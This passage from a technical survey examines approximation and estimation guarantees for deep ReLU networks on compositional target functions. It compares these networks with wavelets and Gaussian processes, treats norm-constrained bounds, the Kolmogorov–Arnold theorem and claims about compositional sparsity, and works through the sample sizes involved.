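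Even with A = 1, the threshold τ in the theory is about 2 × 10^(-21) for n = 1,000 and 3 × 10^(-58) for n = 100,000. The second value is below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. With τ this small, the penalty is almost a count of the nonzero parameters and is about as hard to minimise. Ohn and Kim's algorithm reduces the penalised error step by step but may not find the minimum. In their experiments, they choose λ and τ using held-out data.

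The experiments test the estimator on six functions of ten variables, two of them compositions, with samples of 100 and 200. The network has five hidden layers of 100 units. For all six functions, the penalised network has lower errors than kernel ridge regression, nearest neighbours, random forests and an unpenalised network, though its results vary more between runs than those of the first three methods. For the two compositions, it keeps between 37% and 47% of its roughly 41,600 parameters. The number kept is roughly 80 to 190 times the sample size, whereas in the theory S is smaller than n. The experiments therefore support the penalty as a practical method but don't test the theory's explanation of why it works.

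The results do not require normal noise. Ohn and Kim allow any noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Madrid Padilla, Tansey and Chen (2020), in *Quantile regression with ReLU Networks*, estimate the median or another quantile of Y for each input, instead of the mean. For the median, this means minimising absolute rather than squared error, so extreme observations have less influence. They prove minimax rates for compositions even with heavy-tailed noise, as long as the density of Y near the quantile stays above a positive constant.

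### Consistency without sparsity

Kim, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions*, study fully connected networks in which the number of inputs, the number of outputs and the total number of hidden units all grow more slowly than the sample size n. Such a network can still have more weights than data points. One of their examples, trained on 50,000 points, has 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, for a total of 1,023,001 parameters.

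They define the features of a layer as the eigenvectors of WᵀW, where W is its weight matrix. Their main theorem shows that the leading features of the trained network converge to those of the best network as n grows. The predictions can still be poor, because later layers can magnify small errors in earlier ones. The predictions also converge if the depth is fixed, the layers magnify errors by at most a fixed factor, and the outputs of the hidden layers are effectively low-dimensional. If those outputs fill all the available dimensions, the total width has to stay below about √n, so the network has fewer parameters than data points.

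The theorem proves consistency (the error tends to 0) but gives no rate comparable to φ_n. The proof uses the compositional structure only to show that a network of this shape can approximate f. It also assumes that the data come from a noisy version of such a network, that the best weights are unique apart from symmetries such as reordering units, and that the training procedure contracts towards them once it is close. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this last condition may be impossible to check directly in complex models.

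In their simulation, the target is itself a network with two hidden layers of five units. With 500 data points, a network of the same shape has a mean squared test error of 0.05, and the network with 1,000 units per layer has an error of 0.21. With 50,000 points, both reach 0.01, so the extra width does not increase the error in this example once there is enough data. The simulation does not test how the error depends on the structure of a general composition.

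### Wavelets

Some established methods cannot take advantage of compositional structure. A wavelet series writes f as a weighted sum of fixed functions, each a product of d one-variable wavelets, and estimates the weights (the coefficients) from the data. Schmidt-Hieber applies it to functions of the form h(x_1 + … + x_d), where h has smoothness α of at most 1. Sparse networks with a small optimisation gap have a prediction error of at most order n^(-2α/(2α+1)) log³ n for these functions. For wavelet series with uniformly distributed inputs, the worst-case error is at least of order

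n^(-2α/(2α+d)),

which is the rate for a generic function of d variables.

This happens because each wavelet is concentrated on a small box, while h(x_1 + … + x_d) is constant along planes that cut diagonally through these boxes, so describing it takes many wavelets. For boxes of side about 2^(-j), Schmidt-Hieber finds a function h for which on the order of 2^(jd) coefficients have size of order 2^(-j(2α+d)/2). Including a coefficient in the estimate adds a variance of at least 1/n to the prediction error, and leaving it out adds the square of the coefficient. If we choose j so that these squares are about 1/n, each coefficient adds at least about 1/n to the error whether or not we include it. The total is then at least about 2^(jd)/n, which is about n^(-2α/(2α+d)).

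The bound holds for every choice of which coefficients to include, even one made with full knowledge of f. It extends to smoother h if the wavelets have enough vanishing moments, meaning that they are orthogonal to low-degree polynomials. But it applies only to wavelets built from the original coordinates. A statistician who suspected that f depends only on the sum could avoid the bound by estimating h with one-variable wavelets.

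### Gaussian processes

Gaussian process regression is a Bayesian method. It starts from a prior distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal, with a covariance given by a kernel. The data then turn the prior into a posterior distribution, whose mean serves as the estimate. Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions*, study generalised additive models in which all the functions are Lipschitz. The minimax rate for the squared error is n^(-2/3), up to logarithms. They prove that no Gaussian process with mean zero can do better in the worst case than

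n^(-(2+d)/(2+2d)),

whatever its kernel, even if the kernel changes with n. This is slower than n^(-2/3) for every d of at least 3.

The posterior mean is a linear function of the data, and one of the two proofs uses this fact. Suppose the target is one of m mutually orthogonal functions, each with mean square r². A linear method cannot isolate the function that is present. It has to estimate a component along all m functions, and each estimate adds noise with a variance of about 1/n. If m/n is at least r², the worst-case squared error is of order r², no better than always guessing zero. A nonlinear method can pick out the one component with a clear signal.

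Giordano and colleagues prove a stronger bound of n^(-2/(2+d)) for Gaussian processes built from wavelets. The table compares the bounds for d = 8, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Method and target | Squared error | Samples for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, generalised additive | n^(-2/3) | 1,000 |
| Any Gaussian process, at best | n^(-5/9) | 4,000 |
| Gaussian process built from wavelets, at best | n^(-1/5) | 10^10 |
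| Best possible, generic Lipschitz function | n^(-1/5) | 10^10 |

The bound for all Gaussian processes leaves only a modest gap. Its exponent never falls below 1/2, however many variables there are, so it does not show that every Gaussian process suffers from the curse of dimensionality. Giordano and colleagues conjecture that the bound can be improved, but it is not known whether all kernels share the problem of the wavelet priors.

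The constants also limit what the theorem implies in practice. For d = 8, the bound on the posterior mean requires at least 2 · 10! (about 7.3 million) observations, and the constant in front of the unsquared rate is about 0.00006. The proof uses a continuous version of the regression model, which is equivalent to the usual one for large n. The theorem does not cover methods that first learn a nonlinear map to a few features and then apply a Gaussian process to those features.

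A slow rate also worsens uncertainty estimates, which are a main reason for using Gaussian processes. The region where the posterior places most of its probability is either much wider than necessary or fails to contain f. This problem concerns f as a whole, and Giordano and colleagues note that estimates of particular quantities, such as an average of f, may still be reliable.

### Deep Gaussian processes

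A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one random function into another, as a deep network does with its layers. *Posterior contraction for deep Gaussian process priors* (2021) analyses priors that first choose a compositional structure at random and then place a Gaussian process on each component. These priors achieve the rate φ_n, up to logarithmic factors, even when the structure and smoothness are unknown, so methods other than neural networks can also exploit compositions.

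*Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024) explains that a deep Gaussian process with fixed settings is too inflexible to adapt to an arbitrary structure. A more recent version gives each variable of each component its own random scale instead of selecting variables outright. A very small scale makes the component nearly constant in that variable, so the posterior can effectively drop irrelevant variables.

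*Deep Gaussian Process Priors for Bayesian Inference in Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2023) extends the comparison to problems where the learner observes f only through a nonlinear transformation. Deep Gaussian processes again adapt to the compositional structure, while an ordinary Gaussian process can converge substantially more slowly for generalised additive targets. The lower bounds in this setting cover only particular families of Gaussian processes, because the posterior is no longer Gaussian and the argument for arbitrary kernels no longer applies.

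## Networks with more parameters than data: bounds on weight size instead of number

The regression theorems keep the number of nonzero parameters S below the sample size n, because their error bound contains the term S L log(n)/n. Large trained networks break this condition. For the image-recognition network VGG-19, S/n alone is about 119. If the target takes values between 0 and 1, always guessing 0 has an error of at most 1, so a bound above 119 is useless. Yet such networks often predict well, so the number of parameters seems to be a poor measure of how much noise they fit.

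When a network has more parameters than data points, the usual approach is to limit the size of the weights instead of their number. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks* (Jiao, Wang and Yang, 2022) traces the idea to Bartlett, who pointed out in 1998 that the size of the weights matters more for generalisation than the size of the network. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to compositional targets.

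### The norm budget

The Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a network with weight matrices A_0, …, A_L and biases b_0, …, b_(L−1), Huang and colleagues multiply the norms of all the layers:

κ(θ) = ‖A_L‖_F · Π_{i=0..L−1} √(‖A_i‖_F² + ‖b_i‖² + 1).

The 1 under the root comes from treating each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The norm budget κ is an upper limit on this product.

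The network for |x − 1/2| with two hidden units has κ(θ) = √2 · √3.5, or about 2.65. Replacing each hidden unit with k identical copies and dividing the output weights by k leaves the function unchanged. The number of parameters grows from 6 to 6k, but κ(θ) falls slightly, to √(5 + 2/k). With k = 1,000, the network has 6,000 parameters and κ(θ) is about 2.24.

The product of the layers' norms suits a composition because layers act one after another. Each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor equal to its norm, and the ReLU never increases a distance, so the product bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The product also stays the same under rescaling that has no effect on the output. In a network without biases, for example, multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 changes the sum of the squared weights but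 not the product of the norms.

Weight decay, a common training technique, adds a small multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training error. In a network without biases, rescaling the layers can reduce this sum to a minimum of (L + 1)κ(θ)^(2/(L+1)), reached when all L + 1 layers have the same norm. Weight decay therefore indirectly penalises κ(θ), the product of the layer norms.

### One Hölder function

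Theorem 1 of Huang and colleagues covers a function of t variables with smoothness β and Hölder radius 1. Let m again be the largest integer strictly below β. The depth is fixed at L = 2⌈log₂(t + m)⌉ + 2, and for every budget κ ≥ 1 some network within the budget has an error of at most order

κ^(-2β/(2 + t(L+1))).

Any width above a threshold of order κ^((2t+β)/(2 + t(L+1))) works, since the extra units can have zero weights.

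The construction blends Taylor polynomials with bump functions, as Schmidt-Hieber's does, but it squares numbers differently. It starts from the identity

x² = ∫_0^1 2σ(x − b) db,

which holds for x in [0,1], and replaces the integral with an average over k evenly spaced values of b:

(2/k) Σ_{i=1..k} σ(x − (2i − 1)/(2k)).

This is a network with one hidden layer of k units and an error of at most 1/(2k²). Its norm product is 3 for k = 1 and falls towards 2.31 as k grows, so greater accuracy requires more width but not a larger norm product. An error of 10^(-6) requires 708 units, compared with 26 for the deep sawtooth network, but in the sawtooth network the norms of the successive tent maps multiply. Jiao and colleagues introduced the wide squaring network to control the norm. With a slightly different norm, their bound for the sawtooth network grows by a factor of about 7/4 with each tent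 map, reaching about 358 for nine tent maps.

Depth is expensive for another reason too. The construction runs about g^t small networks in parallel, where g is again the number of grid cells along each side of the cube. Squared Frobenius norms add up, so N parallel networks can multiply the norm of every layer by about √N. With L hidden layers and an output layer, this gives a factor of g^(t(L+1)/2). The steep sides of the bumps contribute another factor of g, so

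κ is of order g^(t(L+1)/2 + 1), while the error is of order g^(-β).

For t = β = 2, the depth is 6, κ is of order g^8 and the error is of order κ^(-1/4). Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 requires g = 10 and κ = 10^8, and each additional hidden layer would multiply κ by 10. With the constants included, the proof's bound on κ is about 9 × 10^22 for the same grid.

Jiao and colleagues avoid this penalty by measuring each layer by the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit. Parallel networks share no units, so combining them increases this norm only in the output layer. The resulting error is of order κ^(-β/(t+1)), or κ^(-2/3) in the example, and the exponent does not depend on depth. Huang and colleagues prefer the Frobenius norm because it is closer to weight decay.

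### Balancing norm against data

To bound the estimation error, Huang and colleagues use the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of networks can fit pure noise. Give each of the n inputs a random sign, +1 or −1, and find the network whose outputs match the signs best, judged by the average product of output and sign. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of this best match. Golowich and colleagues proved that for networks within the budget it is at most

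(√(2L log 2) + 1) κ/√n.

Golowich and colleagues' proof removes one layer at a time and replaces it with its norm, so the bound does not contain the width. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* explains why the depth L has so little effect. Each removal introduces a factor of 2, but the proof applies this step to an exponential of the match between the network's outputs and random signs. Taking the logarithm at the end turns 2^L into a factor of order √L.

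For networks with clipped outputs, the training error then differs from the expected error on new data by at most order κ/√n at fixed depth. Adding the squared approximation error gives a prediction error of order

κ/√n + κ^(-4β/(2 + t(L+1))).

For t = β = 2, the second term is κ^(-1/2). The two terms are equal when κ = n^(1/3), which gives a prediction error of order n^(-1/6). With n = 10^12, the budget κ is 10,000 and the guaranteed error is 0.01, ignoring constants. The width has to be at least n^(1/8), or about 32, and the same guarantee holds for a width of a million. The minimax rate n^(-2/3) would give an error of 10^(-8) with this much data.

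| Guarantee for t = β = 2 | Prediction error | Samples for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited number of parameters | n^(-2/3) | 10^3 |
| Deep, Frobenius norm | n^(-1/6) | 10^12 |
| Deep, largest sum of weights | n^(-2/7) | 10^7 |
| Shallow, variation norm | n^(-2/3) | 10^3 |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The last row is a result by Yang and Zhou, which *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* summarises, for networks with one hidden layer and a bounded variation norm. This norm is roughly the sum over all units of the absolute output weight times the size of the input weights. These networks reach the minimax rate up to logarithms for β below (t + 3)/2, again with no upper limit on the width. So having more parameters than data does not by itself force a slow rate.

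The slower rate for deep networks comes largely from the proof. The term κ/√n allows for the worst network in the class, so the bound cannot fall faster than 1/√n even if the approximation is perfect. Yang and Zhou instead use a localised argument, which considers only networks close to the target. Huang and colleagues describe extending this argument to deep norm-constrained networks as a largely open problem. *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLUᵏ neural networks* (2023) applies approximation bounds for shallow networks to deep networks by treating a shallow network as a special case of a deep one.

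Huang and colleagues also assume bounded observations, which excludes normal noise. The regression theorem of Jiao and colleagues allows normal noise, but its bound has an extra factor of log n.

### Compositions

Theorem 2 covers compositions on a directed acyclic graph with ℓ levels. The node v computes a function of t_v variables with smoothness β_v, effective smoothness β_v* and Hölder radius 1. With m_v the largest integer strictly below β_v, the network has depth L = 2ℓ · max_v ⌈log₂(t_v + m_v)⌉ + 2ℓ, and its error is at most of the order of the largest value, over all nodes v, of

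κ^(-2β_v*/(2ℓ + (L + ℓ)t_v)).

Again, any width above a threshold works. The exponent depends on the number of variables of each component and on the number of levels ℓ, but not on the total number of inputs d. The number of levels matters because the norms of composed networks multiply, so each level can have a norm of only about κ^(1/ℓ), and the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/ℓ. In the bounds based on parameter counts, the number of levels affected only the constants, because parameter counts add.

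A balanced binary tree has ℓ = log₂ d levels. If every component has smoothness 2, the approximation error is of order κ^(-1/(4 log₂ d)) and the prediction error is of order

n^(-1/(4 log₂ d + 2)).

For the eight-variable tree this is n^(-1/14). The next table gives the sample sizes for a prediction error of 0.01, calculated from the exponents alone.

| Inputs d | Tree, norm bound | Generic function, norm bound | Tree, φ_n | Generic function, minimax |
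|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10^28 | 10^49 | 10^3 | 10^6 |
| 64 | 10^52 | 10^549 | 10^3 | 10^34 |
| 1,024 | 10^84 | 10^12,805 | 10^3 | 10^514 |

Within the norm-based theory, compositional structure greatly improves the guarantee. But for 8 or 64 inputs, the tree's guarantee is still worse than that of a minimax method for generic functions, which ignores the structure. The tree's exponent becomes better only at about 113 inputs. At 128 inputs, it is 1/30, compared with 1/33 for the generic method.

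The constant in the approximation bound also depends on d, because up to d/2 component networks run in parallel. In this example, the constant grows at most in proportion to (log₂ d)(d/2 + 1)^(7/8). This limit on its growth relies on the Hölder radius being 1, which keeps every Lipschitz constant at or below 1, and even multiplying two numbers in [0,1] needs a larger radius.

### Are the rates sharp, and are real norms small?

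No lower bound shows that these slow rates are necessary. Huang and colleagues prove none for the Frobenius norm and state that neither their approximation bound nor their estimation bound is known to be sharp. For their own norm, Jiao and colleagues prove that the worst-case error is at least of order

(κ√L)^(-2β/(t − 2β)) if t > 2β.

The lower bound holds because a class with small Rademacher complexity cannot reproduce every pattern of upward and downward bumps. For t = 8 and β = 2, the lower bound falls like κ^(-1) at fixed depth and the upper bound like κ^(-2/9), which leaves a wide gap. For t = β = 2, the lower bound does not apply. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) extends both bounds. *Error bounds in Sobolev norms for approximations* (2026), which also measures errors in the derivatives, again leaves open whether deep networks with limited norms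 can achieve better rates.

The product of Frobenius norms can be very large even when no weight matrix lengthens any vector. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) considers such matrices with rank r. If each matrix preserves length in r perpendicular directions, its Frobenius norm is √r, and the bound requires on the order of r^L samples. A 1,000 × 1,000 orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths but has a Frobenius norm of about 32. Six of them give a product of 10^9, so κ/√n falls below 1 only when n exceeds 10^18. Replacing the parameter count with this product therefore does not necessarily give a useful bound for a real network.

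Trained networks can have more moderate products under other norms. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* reports an experiment with networks that solve a differential equation in two variables. The networks have two hidden layers and a smooth activation function, and training does not limit their norms. Widening the layers from 16 to 512 units multiplied the number of parameters by 785.5, but the median product of norms, measured as Jiao and colleagues do, grew only by a factor of 3.83. The median relative error fell from 1.34% to 0.10%. The widest network had about 265,000 parameters, while training evaluated the equation at fewer than 17,000 points. However, the experiment did not involve noisy regression, and a small norm measured after training does not meet the theorem's condition, which limits the norms of the whole class in advance.

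The theorems of Huang and colleagues also concern the network with the smallest training error within a limit on weight size. Ordinary training imposes no such limit and may not find that network. Penalising large weights is closer to practice. Jiao and colleagues add λκ(θ) to the training error, with λ of order n^(-1/2), and recover their rate without a fixed limit, but only for data without noise. Huang and colleagues leave the rates for penalised training open. They suggest that such rates could help explain why training often seems to favour solutions with small norms even when the training objective does not penalise large ones.

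## Which functions are compositional in this sense

The favourable guarantees, whether they limit the number of parameters or the size of the weights, all assume that the target is a composition of functions of few variables. Several standard statistical models satisfy this assumption. Two general theorems that seem to make almost every function compositional do not provide the smooth components and fixed number of levels that the error bounds require.

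### Models that fit

The table lists five kinds of target. "Any" marks linear functions, sums and products, which have every order of smoothness. The last column is the exponent of 1/ε in the network size, assuming all later functions are Lipschitz.

| Target | Variables t_i by level | Smoothness β_i by level | What sets the rate | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of N products of one-variable functions | 1, d, N | β, any, any | one-variable factors | 1/β |
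| Single-index model h(a·x) | d, 1 | any, β | h | 1/β |
| Multi-index model g(Ax) | d, s | any, β | g | s/β |
| Balanced binary tree | 2, …, 2 | β, …, β | every node | 2/β |
| Hierarchy of 3 × 3 image patches | 9, …, 9 | β, …, β | every patch function | 9/β |

The first row is the sparse tensor product. Each product has d variables, but Schmidt-Hieber treats it as a function of smoothness at least βd, so the ratio of its number of variables to its smoothness is at most 1/β. The Hölder radius he needs is N(2^d K^d + 1), which is about 10^30 N for K = 1 and d = 100. As with the additive models, a direct construction avoids this constant. If the factors lie between −1 and 1, a binary tree of multiplications increases their errors by a factor of at most d.

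In a single-index model, the target depends on the inputs only through one weighted sum a·x. A multi-index model uses s such sums, collected in the matrix A, and applies a function g to them. Huang and colleagues point out that this structure is not sparse, since every sum may involve all d inputs, but their bounds still apply with s in place of d. The first affine map of a network computes the sums exactly, using sd weights. With 1,000 inputs, s = 2, β = 2 and ε = 0.01, this takes 2,000 weights, and approximating g takes on the order of 100 more, ignoring constants. A generic function of 1,000 variables with the same smoothness would require on the order of 10^1,000 weights.

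Images are the usual motivation for the last row. Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, describe corners as arrangements of edges, and objects such as cars as arrangements of local shapes. A convolutional network matches this description because each unit takes its input from a small patch of the previous layer. The network also uses the same weights at every position, but Poggio and Fraser note that their argument does not depend on this.

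A function that depends only on a small image patch can still be hard to approximate. With nine pixels and smoothness 2, the exponent is 4.5, so an accuracy of 0.01 takes on the order of 10^9 parameters for a single patch. An edge detector is much easier to approximate because it sums the pixels with fixed weights and then applies a function of one variable. It is a single-index model with exponent 1/2 and needs on the order of ten parameters for that function. For image features, the assumption therefore has to restrict the function computed on each patch as well as the patch size.

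These models simply assume a structure. Dahmen (2022), in *Compositional Sparsity, Approximation Classes, and Parametric Transport Equations*, derives one from physics. A transport equation describes how a flow carries a substance along, and the flow's velocity may depend on many uncertain parameters. Following the flow for a long time is the same as following it for many short times in succession, so the solution is naturally a composition. If the velocity is an affine function of p parameters, a network can approximate the flow's paths in m spatial dimensions with a number of weights of order

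p (e^(ΛT)/ε)^(m+1),

up to logarithmic factors. Here T is the duration, and Λ limits how quickly the velocity changes from place to place.

The exponent does not depend on the number of parameters p. For m = 1, p = 20, ΛT = 1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 1.5 million, while an earlier bound that uses only Lipschitz smoothness in all 22 variables gives 10^44. Raising ΛT to 5 increases the formula's count to 4.4 billion, because errors grow along the flow as they do in any long composition.

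### Kolmogorov and Arnold's theorem

Kolmogorov proved in 1957, building on work with Arnold, that every continuous function on [0,1]^d has the form

f(x_1, …, x_d) = Σ_{q=0..2d} g_q(Σ_{p=1..d} ψ_{p,q}(x_p)),

where all the functions g_q and ψ_{p,q} are continuous and have one variable. For d = 8 there are 153 of them. Everything else is addition, so every continuous function seems to be as easy to approximate as an additive model.

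The theorem says nothing about smoothness, however, and a decomposition can move roughness from one function to another. Dahmen expresses this with an identity: for any invertible map h,

f ∘ g = (f ∘ h) ∘ (h^(-1) ∘ g).

The identity function x on [0,1] can also be written as the square of √x. The first component, √x, has smoothness only 1/2, so this form makes an easy function look hard to approximate. A function of many variables can also look easier to approximate than it is, if we count the variables of each component but ignore how rough the component is.

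Metric entropy limits how smooth the components can be. In later versions of the theorem, the inner functions are the same for every f, and there is a single outer function g, so g alone carries all the information about f. Suppose that g had smoothness α, with a fixed Hölder radius, for every f in a Hölder ball of smoothness β. Describing g to within ε/(2d + 1) would be enough to describe f to within ε, and this takes on the order of ε^(-1/α) bits. But the ball of d-variable functions requires on the order of ε^(-d/β) bits. Therefore

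α ≤ β/d.

With d = 8 and β = 2, the outer function can have smoothness at most 1/4, so its exponent is at least 4, which is the exponent for a generic function of eight variables. The outer function also magnifies errors in the inner functions. For a final error of 0.01, the inner functions would have to be accurate to about 0.01⁴ = 10^(-8). The effective smoothness β* of each inner function is its own smoothness times α, so an inner function whose own smoothness is at most 1 is effectively at least as rough as the outer function.

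Even a smoothness of β/d is not guaranteed. Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *The Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem revisited*, notes that the outer function can vary wildly even when f is smooth. The inner functions are continuous but rough, and resemble the Cantor function, which climbs from 0 to 1 although it is flat almost everywhere. These problems led to a long dispute about whether the theorem explains anything about neural networks. Girosi and Poggio called it irrelevant in the title of a 1989 paper, and a 1991 reply by Kůrková called it relevant.

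### Space-filling curves

Schmidt-Hieber's new version of the theorem quantifies the loss of smoothness exactly. A space-filling curve is a continuous map γ from [0,1] onto the cube [0,1]^d. By Netto's theorem, γ cannot have an inverse when d ≥ 2. If it did, every function f on the cube would be the composition of the fixed map γ^(-1), which turns d numbers into one, and the one-variable function f ∘ γ.

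He solves this by interleaving digits. In binary, 0.625 is 0.101 and 0.375 is 0.011. Taking digits from the two numbers in turn gives 0.100111, from which we can recover both. But the outer function may have jumps. For f(x_1, x_2) = x_2, combined values just below 1/2 come from points with x_2 close to 1, while the value 1/2 comes from a point with x_2 = 0.

Doubling every digit and reading the result in base 3 removes these jumps. The example becomes 0.200222, or about 0.702. Because the digit 1 never occurs, gaps separate the possible values, just as they separate the codes in bit extraction. The possible values form the Cantor set, whose dimension is log 2/log 3, or about 0.63. If f has smoothness β of at most 1, the outer function on this set has smoothness

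α = (β/d) · (log 2/log 3).

The exponent for approximating the outer function is the dimension of the set divided by α, which equals d/β. For d = 8 and β = 1, a function of eight variables with smoothness 1 has become a function of one variable with smoothness 0.079. Both have exponent 8, so the new form is no easier to approximate.

It can be harder for smoother functions. Even if f just returns one of its inputs, the outer function cannot be smoother than this formula allows for β = 1. So with d = 8 and β = 2, the exponent is 8 instead of 4.

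Schmidt-Hieber also builds the corresponding ReLU network. Its first layers extract K binary digits from each input and combine them, which takes on the order of Kd parameters. The last hidden layer stores the outer function and has 2^(Kd) + 1 units. For d = 8 and K = 7, the network has 17 hidden layers, and the last one has about 7 × 10^16 units. Nearly all the layers compute the inner function, but nearly all the parameters belong to the outer one. (The error bound is for an average error, because the digit extraction fails on small sets of inputs.)

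The theorem can still be useful for special classes of functions. *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem* (2019) proves a bound for functions when deep ReLU networks can efficiently approximate their outer functions. This assumption takes the place of the smoothness and few variables assumed elsewhere, but Schmidt-Hieber observes that it is difficult to tell what the assumption means for a function of given smoothness.

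### Everything a computer can compute quickly

The second general theorem, due to Poggio and Fraser, is that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. They call a function of d variables compositionally sparse if it is a composition of at most polynomially many functions, each with at most a constant number of variables. A function is efficiently computable if it can be computed in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the input. For functions of real numbers, they also require Lipschitz continuity.

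Danhofer and colleagues prove the theorem using Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates such as AND, OR and NOT that act on bits. The proof has four steps:

1. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a tape of cells and a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time. The content of a cell after one step depends only on that cell, its neighbours and the state of the head.
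2. Writing the tape's contents after each step in a new row gives a grid in which every entry is a function of a few entries in the row above. This grid is a circuit. With a more careful construction, T steps take on the order of T log T gates, or about 20 million for a million steps.
3. If a gate has many inputs, a tree of two-input gates replaces it. An AND of 12 bits, for example, becomes 11 ANDs of two bits.
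4. The gates are the component functions, and each has at most two inputs.

Small ReLU networks can compute the gates exactly. For bits x and y, AND is σ(x + y − 1), OR is 1 − σ(1 − x − y) and NOT is 1 − x. A polynomial-size circuit therefore becomes a polynomial-size network.

Real inputs have infinitely many digits, so Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, states the theorem for a fixed precision. If inputs have n bits and outputs have m bits, there is a network whose size and depth are polynomial in n + m and whose error is at most 2^(-m). The size therefore grows like a power of log(1/ε), much more slowly than the size needed to approximate any Hölder ball.

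Such small networks are possible because most smooth functions are not efficiently computable. A Hölder ball contains uncountably many functions, but there are only countably many computer programs. Some functions of eight variables with smoothness 2 take on the order of 10^8 bits to describe, even to within ε = 0.01. Most tree functions with arbitrary Hölder components are not efficiently computable either, although they take fewer bits to describe. An efficiently computable function may also need far more levels than a fixed compositional class allows, so neither class contains the other.

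### Levels, steepness and an unknown graph

In the Hölder theorems, the composition stays fixed as ε shrinks, whereas the circuit theorem uses a separate circuit for each precision, and the number of levels may grow with both the precision and the number of inputs d. Some growth with d is unavoidable if the output depends on all d inputs, because with two inputs per function and L levels, it can depend on at most 2^L of them, so at least log_2 d levels are needed.

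Errors can grow enormously over this many levels. For L levels with Lipschitz constant C, Poggio's bound on the growth factor is L · C^(L−1), which is about 5 × 10^303 when C = 2 and L = 1,000. If the components were arbitrary smooth functions of two variables with β = 2, each would need on the order of 10^305 parameters or more for the whole composition to be accurate to 0.01.

Circuits avoid this because they work with bits. For example, the AND gate

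2σ(x + y − 1.25) − 2σ(x + y − 1.75)

returns exactly 0 or 1 even if each input is off by up to 1/8, so errors do not accumulate. What makes the construction work is digital error correction, and smoothness plays no part in it.

The remaining difficulty is turning real numbers into bits, since each bit of x jumps at certain values of x and the output of a ReLU network is continuous. In Poggio's theorem, the network receives the bits as input. If f is Lipschitz, rounding x to n bits is harmless because it changes f(x) by at most a constant times 2^(-n). A network that receives x must extract the bits, and it can only approximate each jump with a steep ramp. It therefore needs a technique such as Nagler's median to handle inputs that fall on the ramps.

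The theorem shows that small networks exist, but not that the assumptions of the regression theorems hold. Those theorems fix the number of levels, the smoothness and the Hölder radius of the regression function, and their constants depend on all three. A circuit that changes with the precision does not fit into such a class. So the theorem does not justify Poggio and Fraser's claim that the assumption of a hierarchical regression function in recent statistics papers "can be avoided" because every practically computable function is compositionally sparse.

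Dahmen anticipated this problem. He uses the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem to show that having few variables per component is not enough, and therefore considers only "tamed" compositions. For these, he limits the Lipschitz norm of every component and the Lipschitz constant of every partial composition from a given level to the output. He then asks how well tamed compositions of complexity M, roughly the total number of component inputs, can approximate the target. If the error falls like M^(-a) and each component has at most s variables, a network needs a number of weights of order

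ε^(-s − (s+1)/a),

up to logarithmic factors. For s = 2, the exponent is 5 if a = 1 and 2.3 if a = 10. If the error falls exponentially with M, it is 2, as for a single Lipschitz function of two variables. A target that requires ever larger compositions is therefore allowed, but the additional complexity shows up in the rate. The constants could still hide an exponential dependence on the number of inputs, and Dahmen makes this an explicit condition.

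Efficient computability does directly limit the number of examples needed to learn a function. In a circuit with a million two-input gates, each gate can be specified with about 44 bits, 20 for each of its two inputs and 4 for its type, so there are at most about 2^44,000,000 such circuits. The circuit with the smallest training error has an estimation error of order (log M)/n, where M is now the number of circuits. Ignoring constants, about three billion examples are enough for an error of 0.01. The same argument applies to short programs in any programming language, so it is not specific to deep networks. It also requires searching through all the circuits. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method can replace this search in general.

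The learner does not know the circuit in advance. Poggio and Fraser call finding a sparse graph perhaps the main challenge in machine learning, and they leave open whether training can find one. A function also has many sparse decompositions, and which one a network learns is among the open problems that Danhofer and colleagues list.

### Main reason or empty condition?

Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, makes the strongest case for compositional sparsity. He argues that it explains why deep networks escape the curse of dimensionality, why training remains tractable and why networks generalise better than classical capacity measures predict. On his view, any task a computer can perform efficiently already has this structure, so we don't need to assume that natural tasks are special. Danhofer and colleagues are more cautious about whether the structure makes learning efficient.

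The opposite view is that compositional sparsity is too broad to explain much by itself, because it does not separate tasks on which deep networks succeed from tasks on which they fail. A network with random weights computes an efficiently computable, and therefore compositionally sparse, function, and so does a network that has memorised noise. An encryption function is also compositionally sparse, though it is designed to be impossible to learn from examples.

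Requiring a polynomial number of components barely restricts a single task. Poggio and Fraser explain that their definition assumes a sequence of functions with more and more inputs, such as detecting a car in larger and larger images. For images of one fixed size, any finite number of components counts as polynomial. Polynomials also differ greatly in size. With d = 1,024 inputs, d² is about a million, but d^10 is about 10^30.

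Poggio's 2026 definition of sparsity requires a graph of fixed depth, but his theorem gives a depth that grows polynomially with the number of bits, so it does not prove sparsity in that sense. If the depth stays fixed as the number of inputs grows, the function can depend on only a fixed number of them, which excludes even the sum of all the inputs.

Poggio also makes a testable prediction about transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers contain pairs of fully connected layers called MLP blocks, and he predicts that, after suitable reordering, almost all the weights in these blocks are unnecessary. The number needed in each row or column should depend on how many variables a component has, not on the width of the layer. He mentions evidence, without naming a study, that pruning can remove up to 99% of a language model's weights in some cases.

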